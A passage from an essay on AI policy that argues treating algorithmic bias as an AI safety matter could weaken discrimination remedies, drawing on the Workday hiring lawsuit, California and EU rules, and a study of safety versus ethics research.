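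Derek Mobley sued the company Workday for discrimination, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and been rejected every time. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court had not decided whether the software discriminated, but the claim did not depend on whether the software was safe or had caused anything dangerous to happen.

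This remedy has weakened in the United States. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, though people can still bring their own lawsuits. Some states have strengthened their rules. California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025, two days after Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI. The regulations make an employer's tests for bias, or lack of tests, relevant if an applicant sues. A performance gap in hiring can therefore have serious legal consequences in California, even though SB 53 doesn't treat it as a catastrophic risk.

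European liability law draws a similar line. A new directive on defective products covers software sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. According to the directive's introduction, discrimination alone does not create a claim, although people can still use other laws. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could therefore sue under the directive, but a woman rejected by biased hiring software would have to use discrimination law. If governments weakened that law on the grounds that AI safety rules now covered bias, she could lose her only way to get compensation.

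A narrower loss is attention to harms that are hard to measure. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of the safety papers they studied relied on automated metrics and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. A safety team used to automated tests might count how often a chatbot produces a slur but never ask the people it insulted what else was wrong. These figures cover published research, not the work of company teams, and a safety team could interview people if it wanted to and its managers funded the work.

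The label also affects who takes part in decisions, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue. Silva and Oduro object that companies designed their frameworks internally, without consulting the communities their models affect. Secrecy is easier to justify for some safety tests than for fairness tests, because publishing a method for making a weapon could help somebody make one, while publishing how often a model fails Black users usually carries no such danger. A company that moved its bias tests into a confidential safety process could therefore keep the results from the people best placed to challenge them.

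These losses are avoidable if the safety rules add to discrimination law rather than replace it. The same figures can also support both discrimination claims and injury claims. The family of a child hit by a car wouldn't need to prove discrimination to claim compensation. But if the maker's own tests showed that its detector missed three times as many children as adults, the family could use them as evidence that the car was defective.
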